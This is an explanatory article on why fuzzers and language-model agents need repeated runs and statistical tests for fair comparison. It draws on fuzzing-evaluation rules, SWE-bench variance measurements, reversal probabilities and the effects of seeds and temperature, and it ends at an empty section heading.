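# Repeated runs and statistical tests for comparing AI systems: what fuzzer benchmarking teaches

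## Fuzzers, sampled AI systems and what a run measures

Many computer systems give different results from one run to the next, so running two of them once each doesn't reliably show which is better. A fuzzer, which feeds a program many randomly generated or mutated inputs to find crashes and bugs, finds a different number of them on each run. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it solves a somewhat different set of problems each time. A fair comparison requires running each system repeatedly and using a statistical test to judge whether the gap between the two sets of results is larger than chance would explain. Fuzzing researchers have had written rules for this since 2018. AI researchers still usually run a system once and publish the score, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) point out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*.

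### How a fuzzer works

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) summarizes fuzzing as a loop. The fuzzer starts with a queue of one or more seed files, example inputs such as a short video clip for a video decoder. It picks an input from the queue, mutates it (by flipping a few bits, say) and runs the target, the program under test, on the result. If the target does something new, the fuzzer adds the mutated input to the queue. The loop repeats until the fuzzer reaches a goal or runs out of time.

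What counts as new depends on what the fuzzer observes. A "black box" fuzzer detects only whether the target crashed. A "gray box" fuzzer such as AFL, the most common baseline in the research that Klees and colleagues surveyed, also records which branches of the code each input reached. An input that reaches a new branch is worth keeping even if nothing crashed, because mutating it further may reach deeper code. Because each lucky find becomes the starting point for later ones, two runs that differ slightly in their first minutes can end with very different results.

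A fuzzer's purpose is to find bugs, so the natural score is the number of distinct bugs it finds. That number is hard to use because bugs are rare and many crashing inputs can share one cause. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's own method had classed as different, applied the program's later fixes one at a time, and found that nine fixes accounted for all of them. Many researchers therefore score a fuzzer by code coverage, the amount of the target's code that its inputs reach. *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* (Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, 2026) reports that coverage registers small differences that a bug count misses, but on long runs it levels off and stops separating good fuzzers from better ones. Klees and colleagues also warn that coverage may be only weakly linked to bug-finding. Among the standard benchmarks, Google's FuzzBench compares coverage, while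 Magma puts real, known bugs back into current programs and checks which ones a fuzzer finds.

A fuzzer's score also depends on the target and the length of the run. In experiments by Klees and colleagues, AFL's median crash count on an image converter called gif2png was still zero after 13 hours but had reached 40 after 20 hours. So in fuzzing, a run means one complete, independent execution of a fuzzer on one target for a set time.

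### How a language model samples its output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula divides each score by the temperature T, raises the constant e to the power of each result, and divides each of those values by their total so that the probabilities add up to one (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). The software then draws a token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

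Temperature controls how much the draw favours the leading token. Suppose that only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token scored 2 | Token scored 1 | Token scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At temperature 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned in training. Higher temperatures flatten them, and lower ones sharpen them. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at temperature 0. The software instead always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that two samples of generated code for the same prompt may differ by as little as a renamed variable or as much as a different algorithm.

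Greedy decoding often gives different text on repeated runs, although in theory the text should be the same every time. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which is that a server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes with the load. This changes the model's arithmetic very slightly, which can be enough to make the model choose a different token when two have almost equal scores.

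These small differences matter more in an agent, which is a language model plus a scaffold, the surrounding program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. A coding agent might open a file, read it, edit it and run the tests. Bjarnason and colleagues describe each step as three pieces of text: the context so far, the model's response and the environment's reply. In the scaffolds they studied, the response and the reply both join the context for the next step, so one different token early on (in the name of the first file to open, say) changes what the model reads from then on. Repeated attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solution strategies. Early accidents in a fuzzer's queue likewise affect everything that follows.

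### From pass@1 to a place on a leaderboard

AI benchmarks consist of tasks, such as questions to answer or software issues to fix. A run of an AI system is one attempt at every task. The usual score is pass@1, the probability that the system solves a task in one attempt, averaged over the tasks. More generally, pass@k uses the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), an early and influential paper that used pass@k, found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of its models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, where variety among the attempts helps.

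Pass@1 is a probability, so an evaluator has to estimate it from runs. With ten runs, the evaluator can calculate the share in which the system solved each task and average those shares. With one run, each share is either 0 or 1, so a task that the system would solve six times in ten counts as solved or failed by chance. The evaluator then reports the percentage of tasks solved, and a leaderboard ranks systems by that percentage, sometimes with a point or less between adjacent systems.

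Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a coding agent's score varies between runs with identical settings. They ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which automated tests decide whether a fix works. One agent, built on the model Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of the issues on average, ranging from 61.8% in its worst run to 65.0% in its best. Its run-to-run standard deviation, which measures the spread of its total score across these runs, was 1.1 percentage points.

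If a system solves task i with probability pᵢ, and outcomes on different tasks are independent, the variance of its score over N tasks is the sum of all the pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), divided by N². The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If the Devstral-2 agent had a 63.5% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, twice what Bjarnason and colleagues observed. The observed figure is lower because tasks that a system always solves or always fails add nothing to the sum. The researchers estimate that this agent would succeed in all five of five attempts on 49.1% of the tasks and in none of the five on 23.8%. Most of the variation in its score came from the remaining 27%.

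### Four things called a seed

Both fields use the word "seed", but in fuzzing it has two unrelated meanings. A seed file is an input. A random seed is a number that starts a pseudo-random generator, the routine a program uses to make its "random" choices. The same number always starts the same sequence.

| Term | What it is | What changes when it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Seed file | An example input from which a fuzzer starts mutating | The part of the target that the fuzzer explores first |
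| Fuzzer's random seed | The number behind the fuzzer's random choices | Which inputs it picks and how it mutates them |
| Training seed | The number behind the random choices made in training a model | The model itself |
| Sampling seed | The number behind the draws of tokens | The text that one and the same model produces |

Seed files are part of the experimental set-up, and they can affect the results more than the difference between two fuzzers does. Klees and colleagues ran AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, on a program called nm. The median run found 1,239 crashing inputs with an empty seed file and 24 with a small valid one.

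A random seed has no such meaning of its own, and changing it is just a way to get a fresh, independent run. AFL++, a successor to AFL, lets users fix the seed with a command-line option, but Zhang and colleagues found that runs still differed, partly because tiny variations in the target's running time affect which input the fuzzer picks next. For language models, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the serving software SGLang accepts a sampling seed with each request, so users can repeat an output even at temperatures above 0. A benchmark can also use several sampling seeds to show how much results vary. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which tests models on writing code for 3D objects, compared temperatures using seeds 0, 1 and 2 at each setting and drew error bars from the three results.

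The training seed affects things like a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Sampling one finished model a thousand times doesn't show how the seed affects results. This isn't a problem for choosing between two released models, but it matters a good deal for claiming that a new training method beats an old one.

### One run is one draw

A randomized algorithm is a procedure that makes random choices as part of its logic. Fuzzers are randomized algorithms, and so are language models with sampling switched on. The possible scores of a randomized algorithm form a probability distribution, with some scores more likely than others, and each run draws one score from it.

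*A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) gives a simple example in which a tester feeds random inputs to a program until it fails. The first experiment takes 24 inputs, the second takes 2 and the third takes 274. The mean is 100, which is not close to any of the three results. Such variation is normal. If each input has a 1% chance of causing a failure, the tester needs 100 inputs on average, but the most likely result is a failure on the first input, and half of all experiments end within 69 inputs.

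A fuzzer run yields one count on one target, and these counts can be heavily skewed. An AI system's score is an average over hundreds of tasks, so good and bad luck partly cancel, and scores from repeated runs tend to cluster evenly around their mean. This makes the spread smaller, but the improvements people want to detect are smaller too. Bjarnason and colleagues point to claimed gains of two or three percentage points, which a single lucky run could produce.

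### The vocabulary of a statistical test

Suppose an evaluator runs systems A and B ten times each and matches the runs at random into ten pairs. A scores higher in eight pairs and B in two. The evaluator must then decide whether this is enough evidence that A is better.

The **null hypothesis** is the assumption that the systems do not differ, so each pair is like a fair coin toss. The **p-value** is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Ten fair coin tosses split eight to two or more unevenly, in either direction, about 11% of the time, so the p-value is 0.11. The **significance level** is a threshold the evaluator sets in advance, usually 0.05. It limits how often an evaluator will find a significant difference between systems that do not differ. Since 0.11 is above 0.05, the difference is not statistically significant. Nine wins out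 of ten would have given a p-value of 0.02, which is significant.

**Effect size** is how large the difference is, as opposed to how strong the evidence for it is. In the example it is the share of pairs that A wins, 0.8 in this sample, where 0.5 would mean no difference. **Statistical power** is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. If A would win 70% of pairs in the long run, the power is only about 15% with ten pairs and about 78% with fifty. A result that is not significant may therefore mean only that the evaluator made too few runs.

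A p-value of 0.11 does not mean that there is an 11% chance that A and B are equally good. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), a statement of principles from the American Statistical Association, says that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true. It also doesn't measure how important a difference is, since with enough runs even a trivial difference produces a tiny p-value. The papers behind the fuzzing rules describe p-values too loosely, though their practical advice still holds. Arcuri and Briand equate the p-value with the probability of a false alarm, and Klees and colleagues write that a test gives the likelihood that a difference is real.

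### Where the fuzzing rules came from

The rules began in the wider field of software engineering. Arcuri and Briand reviewed 107 research papers from 2009 and found 16 that used randomized algorithms, for tasks such as generating tests or repairing bugs. Half of the 16 relied on results from a single run. Only five used a statistical test, and none reported a standardized effect size, which readers can compare across programs. Arcuri and Briand advised at least 1,000 runs on each program, or an explanation of why that was impossible. They recommended the Mann-Whitney U test, which uses the rank order of the results, together with the effect size Â12, the share of run pairs in which the first system beats the second, with ties counting half. They also wanted researchers to report every p-value, significant or not. A longer version, *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing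 randomized algorithms* (2014), extended the survey to papers from 2010 and reached the same conclusion about current practice.

Klees and colleagues applied this advice to fuzzing. They examined 32 fuzzing papers and found a problem in every evaluation; 17 papers did not mention the number of runs. Their own experiments, which used more than 50,000 hours of processor time, showed that a single run can make the worse fuzzer look better. They adopted the U test and Â12 from Arcuri and Briand, but left open whether other tests might work as well. They also recommended practices specific to fuzzing: trying several seed files, including an empty one; letting each run last at least 24 hours; and counting known bugs where possible. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) later reviewed 150 fuzzing papers in *SoK* and called the paper by Klees and colleagues the most influential work on how to design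 a fuzzing evaluation.

Klees and colleagues generally made 30 runs per configuration rather than a thousand, because a fuzzing run takes a day and a thousand would occupy one processor core for almost three years for each fuzzer on each target. Repeated runs of AI benchmarks also require a lot of computation. The 120 benchmark runs by Bjarnason and colleagues consumed 25.58 billion tokens, or more than 200 million for each pass through the 500 tasks.

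## How often a single run puts the wrong system first

A single run of each system is more likely to put the wrong one first when the true gap between them is small relative to the spread of their scores. On a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, an agent's score typically has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With one run of each agent, the worse one comes first about 32% of the time when the true gap is 1 point, 8% when it is 3 points and 1% when it is 5 points. Fuzzers are less predictable, and on some targets a single run of each can fail to show a threefold difference.

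### Fuzzers that changed places

Klees and colleagues compared AFL with AFLFast on nm, a program that lists the names defined in compiled code. One AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, and one AFLFast run found around 800. A researcher with only those two runs would have reported that AFL found about 50% more crashing inputs. But over 30 runs of each, the median was about 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast, so the single AFL run had found three times as many as a typical one. Nearly 60% of the 32 papers they surveyed seem to have relied on single runs.

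The nm example shows that a single pair of runs can put the wrong fuzzer first even when the medians differ by a factor of three. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Klees and colleagues picked one pair to illustrate the danger, out of the 900 possible with 30 runs of each fuzzer.

Zhang and colleagues got closer to a rate by using a comparison that researchers had already repeated. They found nine FuzzBench experiments from mid-April to early June 2021 that ran identical versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 targets. Each experiment was meant to run every fuzzer 20 times on every target, but some runs failed on Google's cloud. Across the nine experiments, 106 to 154 runs finished for each pairing of fuzzer and target, an average of 12 to 17 per experiment. Zhang and colleagues then ranked the fuzzers on each target by median coverage, as fuzzing researchers commonly do.

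The image library libpng was the only target on which all 11 fuzzers kept the same order in every experiment. On two others, the font library freetype2 and the network library libpcap, only a few fuzzers changed rank. On the remaining targets the changes could be large, and one fuzzer came second in one experiment and ninth in another. On the download tool curl, Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on 25 May 2021 and lost to it on 29 May.

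Requiring 11 fuzzers to stay in the same order is a demanding standard, because they form 55 pairs and a swap in any pair changes the order. Many of those pairs were also practically tied. The table gives the mean coverage, in regions of code, of four fuzzers on four targets over all nine experiments, with the standard deviation in brackets as a percentage of the mean.

| Target | AFL | AFL++ | Honggfuzz | LibFuzzer |
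|---|---|---|---|---|
| libpng | 1,512 (0.4%) | 2,083 (0.6%) | 2,150 (1.2%) | 1,990 (1.1%) |
| curl | 17,624 (0.4%) | 17,960 (0.6%) | 17,965 (0.5%) | 15,991 (5.3%) |
| jsoncpp | 638 (0.1%) | 638 (0.1%) | 640 (0.1%) | 641 (0.0%) |
| lcms | 2,521 (8.3%) | 3,160 (12.7%) | 3,108 (14.2%) | 3,271 (4.1%) |

On curl, AFL++ and Honggfuzz differ by 5 regions out of almost 18,000, while each varies by about 100 regions from run to run. One would expect two equally good fuzzers to swap places, as these did within four days. On jsoncpp, which reads data files, every fuzzer has reached nearly all the code it will reach, and the order depends on two or three regions. On the colour library lcms, the gaps are larger, but the variation between runs is larger too. libpng is the only one of these four targets on which every gap between the four fuzzers is wide compared with the variation.

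The nine experiments therefore show that a fuzzer's exact rank can mean very little, even when it is based on a dozen or more runs, but not that researchers often preferred a much worse fuzzer. Single-run rankings would have changed more, because one run varies much more than the median of a dozen.

The spread also depended mainly on the target. AFLFast's coverage had a standard deviation of 0.04% of its mean on libpng and 87% on libpcap. A researcher can't measure a fuzzer's variability on one program and assume it holds for another.

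### Coding agents: 60,000 attempts at 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the spread directly. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized model that many researchers build on, and DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B trained further for coding agents. Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. The researchers wrote one scaffold, nano-agent, themselves so that no model could have been trained on it. The other scaffold, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train their model. Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview ran on the researchers' machines and Devstral-2 ran on its developer's servers, so a fault in one piece of software is unlikely to explain the variation.

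The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over ten runs, with the standard deviation, at the temperature each model's developer suggests.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |

The other six configurations used temperature 0 and were no steadier, with standard deviations from 1.0 to 1.8 points. Across all 12, the best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent scored from 28.8% to 32.4%, and Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym from 21.4% to 26.4%. The gap between best and worst grows with the number of runs, so it is a poor way to compare studies. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of ten runs are about three standard deviations apart on average.

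DeepSWE-preview's score on R2E-Gym varies more from run to run than Devstral-2's on nano-agent, partly because there are more tasks that it may solve in one run and fail in another (37% of the benchmark, compared with 27%). In five attempts, DeepSWE-preview would solve an estimated 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time.

A single run is reliable for some comparisons but not others. On nano-agent, Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points, and chance could not plausibly reverse that lead. On R2E-Gym, the same two models are half a point apart, and the standard deviation is three times that gap.

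### The chance of a reversal

The probability that a single run puts the wrong system first can be calculated from the gap between the systems' average scores and the spread of scores across runs. Suppose system A's long-run average score is higher than B's by Δ, and each system's score varies from run to run in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An evaluator runs each system once and subtracts B's score from A's.

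The difference is Δ on average. Because the two runs are independent, their variances add, giving σ² + σ² = 2σ², so the difference has a standard deviation of √2σ. B comes out ahead when the difference falls below zero, which is Δ/(√2σ) standard deviations below its average. The probability of this is

P(reversal) = Φ(−Δ / (√2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. If the systems have different standard deviations, √(σ_A² + σ_B²) replaces √2σ.

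The next table applies the formula to the smallest, median and largest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

| True gap (points) | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| 1 | 16% | 32% | 35% |
| 2 | 2% | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8% | 12% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 1% | 2% |

For Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, the gap is 0.5 points and σ is 1.5, so a single run of each would put DeepSWE-preview first about 41% of the time. This assumes that Devstral-2 is better, which the experiment doesn't establish. With ten runs of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2/10), or 0.67 points, which is larger than the gap. If the true gap is half a point, even ten-run averages would be in the wrong order about 23% of the time.

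The formula relies on scores being roughly normally distributed. Bjarnason and colleagues checked this with the Shapiro-Wilk test and found no significant departure from normality in 11 of the 12 configurations. Ten runs are too few to reveal a moderate departure, so the table's percentages are approximate. The percentages also apply only to these 500 tasks, and a claim about coding tasks in general would be less certain because it also depends on which tasks were chosen.

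The same numbers give the chance that a useless change looks like an improvement. When σ is 1.5 and a change to an agent makes no difference, one run of the new version will beat one run of the old by at least 2 points 17% of the time and by at least 3 points 8% of the time. A developer who tries five such changes, each against a fresh run of the old version, has a 61% chance of seeing at least one gain of 2 points or more.

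A reader of a published comparison faces a harder problem, because the paper gives only the observed gap. When most real differences are small, a large observed gap is more likely to be partly luck. Suppose the true differences between new systems and their predecessors are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and σ is again 1.5. A system that leads by 2 points on single runs is then ahead by only about 0.4 points on average, and it is the worse system about 34% of the time, twice the 17% in the table. The exact figure depends on how large real improvements usually are, but single runs mislead most in fields where improvements are small.

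### Other systems, other benchmarks

Direct counts of reversals on other benchmarks are consistent with this. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The models could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. Each model attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 attempts in all. Over the ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 81.5%, GPT-5 79.6%, Llama 3.1 70B 73.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.2%.

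Mehta then used a bootstrap, a simulation that draws repeatedly from recorded results. Each repetition picked one of the ten attempts at random for each model and question, as if the evaluator had made only one run, and then ranked the four models on the results. In 29.3% of the 10,000 repetitions, the ranking differed from the one based on all ten runs.

That figure counts any change in the order of four models, so the risk for a particular pair is lower. The gaps between neighbours were 1.9, 5.9 and 1.5 points, and the pair separated by 5.9 points would almost never swap places. If the other two pairs swap independently and equally often, each must swap about 16% of the time, since the chance of at least one swap is then 1 − 0.84², or about 0.29. The reversal formula gives 16% for gaps of this size when σ is about 1.2 points, close to the σ that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on a very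 different benchmark.

Mehta's interval around the result, 28.4% to 30.1%, is too narrow. Its width reflects only the randomness of 10,000 simulated draws and leaves out the uncertainty in the models' true accuracies, which Mehta estimated from the same ten runs.

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times on six sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming, science questions and sonnet writing. They compared 12 models, and also ten reasoning strategies (procedures for getting a model to work through a problem), all run on the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. On HotpotQA, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model, o4-mini, outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88%. A single run of each would therefore have failed to put the better strategy first in 23% of cases and the better model first in 12%, counting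 ties as failures.

Working backwards from these percentages through the formula also gives the size of the gaps relative to the noise. A win rate of 77% means a gap of about one standard deviation, and 88% means about 1.7. When the gap was wider, a single run was safe to rely on. For example, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.76 over all six sets of tasks, and the next model, DeepSeek V3.2, averaged 0.65. The 95% confidence intervals, which allow for the variation between runs, were only about 0.01 either side.

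In the same study, Potatmitis and colleagues found that differences between repeated runs accounted for only 1.2% of the variance in the scores of individual questions in the comparison of strategies, and 0.6% in the comparison of models. Most of the variance came from other sources, such as some questions being harder than others. But a small share of that variance can be a large amount for an average score. If each answer scores 0 or 1 and half the answers are right, the variance of a single answer is 0.25. A run effect that accounts for 0.6% of that has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the order of two systems with close scores.

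The largest swings come from benchmarks on which a few hard problems determine most of the score. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested five models on eight contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and repeated the test three times. They scored the models with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 in its first run and 1,483 in its third. If two different players had those ratings, Elo would predict that the higher-rated one wins 88% of the time.

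DeepSeek v3.1 meanwhile rose from 1,365 to 1,580, so MiniMax-M2 was 468 points ahead in the first run and 97 points behind in the third. Kimi K2 stayed between 1,919 and 1,948 and beat both models in every run. Ratings swing this much because each contest has only a few problems. In one contest for the strongest programmers, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which moved its rating for that contest by 1,348 points.

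Scores on a single task can vary just as much for agents that operate office software. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 106 long professional tasks in web applications, with partial credit for each step they get right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 21%, 68% and 0% of the credit in three runs of one task, although the software was reset to the same state each time. On another task, Qwen 3.6 Plus beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 80% to 10% in the first run and lost by 10% to 70% in the third. Shi and colleagues chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, and the average over all 106 tasks is much steadier. Even so, the three leading models scored 43.9%, 43.8% and 43.2%. If each model's overall score had a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, a single run of each would put the first and second in the wrong order 47% of the time, and the first and third 31% of the time.

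### A benchmark whose order held

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its benchmark has 258 scenarios in which an agent must extract information from images and use it in simulated phone apps. The researchers repeated the whole evaluation three times for two models and found standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. They concluded that the variation was small and did not change the ranking.

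The ranking was unlikely to change. GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 tied at 41.5% in the main results, so there was no order between them to reverse. The nearest models below and above them scored 36.4% and 48.1%. With a standard deviation of 1.21 points for each model, the formula gives a chance of about 0.1% that a single run would close the smaller gap, which is 5.1 points.

The top two scores were close, at 48.8% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 48.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ma and colleagues did not report repeated runs for either model. If the true gap is 0.7 points and these models vary as much as the two that were repeated, a single run of each would put the wrong one first 24% to 34% of the time. This range is rough because it relies on standard deviations estimated from only three runs.

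Some of the variation came from the grader, another language model that decides whether each attempt succeeded. When Ma and colleagues had it grade the same recorded attempts three times, the success rates varied, with standard deviations of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4's attempts and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6's. Rerunning an agent and grading its new attempts captures both the agent's variation and the grader's.

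### When training is random too

The comparisons so far have been between finished models. A comparison of training methods must also allow for variation between training seeds. Researchers have met this problem before in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Bjarnason and colleagues recount that Henderson and colleagues had trouble reproducing baseline results in 2018. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues showed that as benchmarks required more computation, researchers came to evaluate only a few runs per task.

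The reversal formula still applies if σ includes both sources of variation. Let σ_t be the standard deviation between models that the same method produces with different training seeds, and σ_s the standard deviation between runs of one finished model. If a researcher trains one model with each method and averages m runs of it, the variance of each method's score is

σ_t² + σ_s²/m.

More runs of the same models shrink only the second term. As an illustration, suppose σ_t is 2 points, σ_s is 1.5 points and the true gap between the methods is 2 points. With one model and one run per method, the worse method ranks first 29% of the time. Unlimited runs of the same two models would lower this only to 24%, while training five models with each method and running each once would lower it to 10%.

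DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B, the model it was trained from, by 15 points on nano-agent and 10.5 on R2E-Gym. Both gaps are much larger than the variation between runs, but the ten runs don't measure how much a second model from the same training process would differ.

### Which gaps are at risk

The true gap must be at least 2.3 standard deviations to keep the chance of a reversal below 5%, and at least 3.3 to keep it below 1%. With σ at 1.5 points, these thresholds are 3.5 and 4.9 points. A gain of 2 or 3 points, which many papers on coding agents report, falls short of both. Gaps of 10 points or more, such as those between DeepSWE-preview and Qwen3-32B, are safe from run-to-run noise on a benchmark of this size.

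On a smaller benchmark, two systems' scores must be further apart for a single run to rank them reliably. The standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so a benchmark with 100 tasks of the same kind would have a σ of about 3.4 points and a 5% threshold of about 7.8. Scores are less noisy on a benchmark that a system has nearly mastered. If an agent always solves 450 of 500 tasks and has an even chance on each of the other 50, its standard deviation is only 0.7 points. But the leading systems on such a benchmark tend to have nearly equal scores, so their order may be no more reliable.

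No single threshold works for fuzzers, because the spread between runs varies so much from target to target. If coverage is roughly normally distributed, the averages from Zhang and colleagues imply that one run each of Honggfuzz and AFL++ would rank them wrongly about 1% of the time on libpng and 49% of the time on curl. The same calculation for LibFuzzer and AFL++ on lcms gives 40%. Crash counts are even riskier. On nm, AFLFast's median was three times AFL's, yet a single run of each still put them in the wrong order.

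## Handling seeds, temperature and the test environment

In a sound comparison, the evaluator keeps the systems and test conditions the same, including software versions, prompts, time limits and hardware, uses a new random seed for every run, and records all of these. Fixing the seed doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. Runs with the same seed usually still differ, and if they don't, repeating them doesn't show how much results vary from one seed to another.

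### Fuzzers with a fixed seed

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a fixed seed makes a fuzzer's runs alike. They gave AFL++ the same random seed every time and made it take inputs from its queue in order, which is as predictable as users can make it without altering the core algorithm. They ran this setup for 23 hours at a time on 20 targets in Google's cloud and got about 100 complete runs on nearly every target. They also did 50 to 68 runs per target with the standard settings.

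They measured throughput, the number of inputs the fuzzer tries in a run, because FuzzBench no longer produced reliable coverage reports in 2025. The table shows six of the targets, with the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Target | Fewest and most inputs tried, fixed seed (millions) | Standard deviation, fixed seed | Standard deviation, standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| openssl | 965 to 1,129 | 2.9% | 4.6% |
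| libpng | 440 to 811 | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| bloaty | 68 to 125 | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| zlib | 267 to 1,655 | 37.2% | 15.5% |
| lcms | 4 to 195 | 44.9% | 36.8% |
| sqlite3 | 47 to 640 | 106.8% | 130.3% |

With the same seed, the fastest run on lcms tried almost 50 times as many inputs as the slowest. The relative spread in throughput was larger with a fixed seed on 12 of the 20 targets and smaller on the other 8, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference overall. Coverage varies less than throughput, but they didn't measure how much coverage varied with a fixed seed.

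The fixed settings changed average throughput significantly on 18 of the 20 targets. On libpng, the average was 653 million inputs with the fixed settings and 993 million with the standard ones. The seed and the queue order changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But it shows that making a fuzzer more predictable can change the performance the evaluator wants to measure.

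To find out how much of the variation came from the machines, Zhang and colleagues modified AFL++ so that it never called the target's code, and again fixed the seed. On their own server, 100 runs completed between 536 and 587 million executions each, with a standard deviation of 1.8% of the mean. In Google's cloud, the fuzzer ran almost four times as fast, but the standard deviation doubled to 3.6% of the mean. The machines alone therefore cause variation of a few percent, much less than most of the real targets showed.

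A private server didn't reliably reduce variation on real targets either. The standard deviation for zlib was 17% on the researchers' server and 37% in the cloud, but for the font library woff2 it was 74% on the server and 31% in the cloud.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fuzzer amplifies tiny disturbances. AFL-type fuzzers spend more effort on inputs that run quickly, so a slight delay can change what the fuzzer does next. An extra branch can also cause an input to be added to the queue in one run but not in another. The researchers plotted throughput over time for two targets. On both, the spread was fairly low for the first 15 minutes and grew rapidly over the next two hours.

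One such disturbance occurred in bloaty, a tool that analyses the size of compiled programs. AFL++ rated bloaty 100% stable, which should mean that the same input always reaches the same code, but within seconds the fuzzer was trying different inputs in runs with the same seed. The cause was the futex system call, which occasionally failed and sent the program down a slightly different internal path without changing its visible behaviour. The fuzzer then kept an input in some runs that it discarded in others. AFL++ missed the problem because it calculates stability only from the inputs it has saved, so a perfect stability score doesn't justify making fewer runs.

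### Coding agents at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness from a language model, much as a fixed seed does for a fuzzer. The table compares Bjarnason and colleagues' ten-run results at the recommended temperatures with those at 0. It shows the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
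|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

At temperature 0, the standard deviation was higher for four agents and unchanged for the other two. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance. But if temperature 0 removed most of the variation, the standard deviations would be much lower.

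The researchers also compared the text of repeated runs. When DeepSWE-preview worked in nano-agent, two runs first differed at a median of the 5th token at its recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the median moved from the 9th token to the 32nd. Temperature 0 only delayed the split, and the runs could still take different paths afterwards.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change part of the web framework Django so that programmers could loop over a set of pages. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed the task. The second searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

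### Why identical requests get different answers

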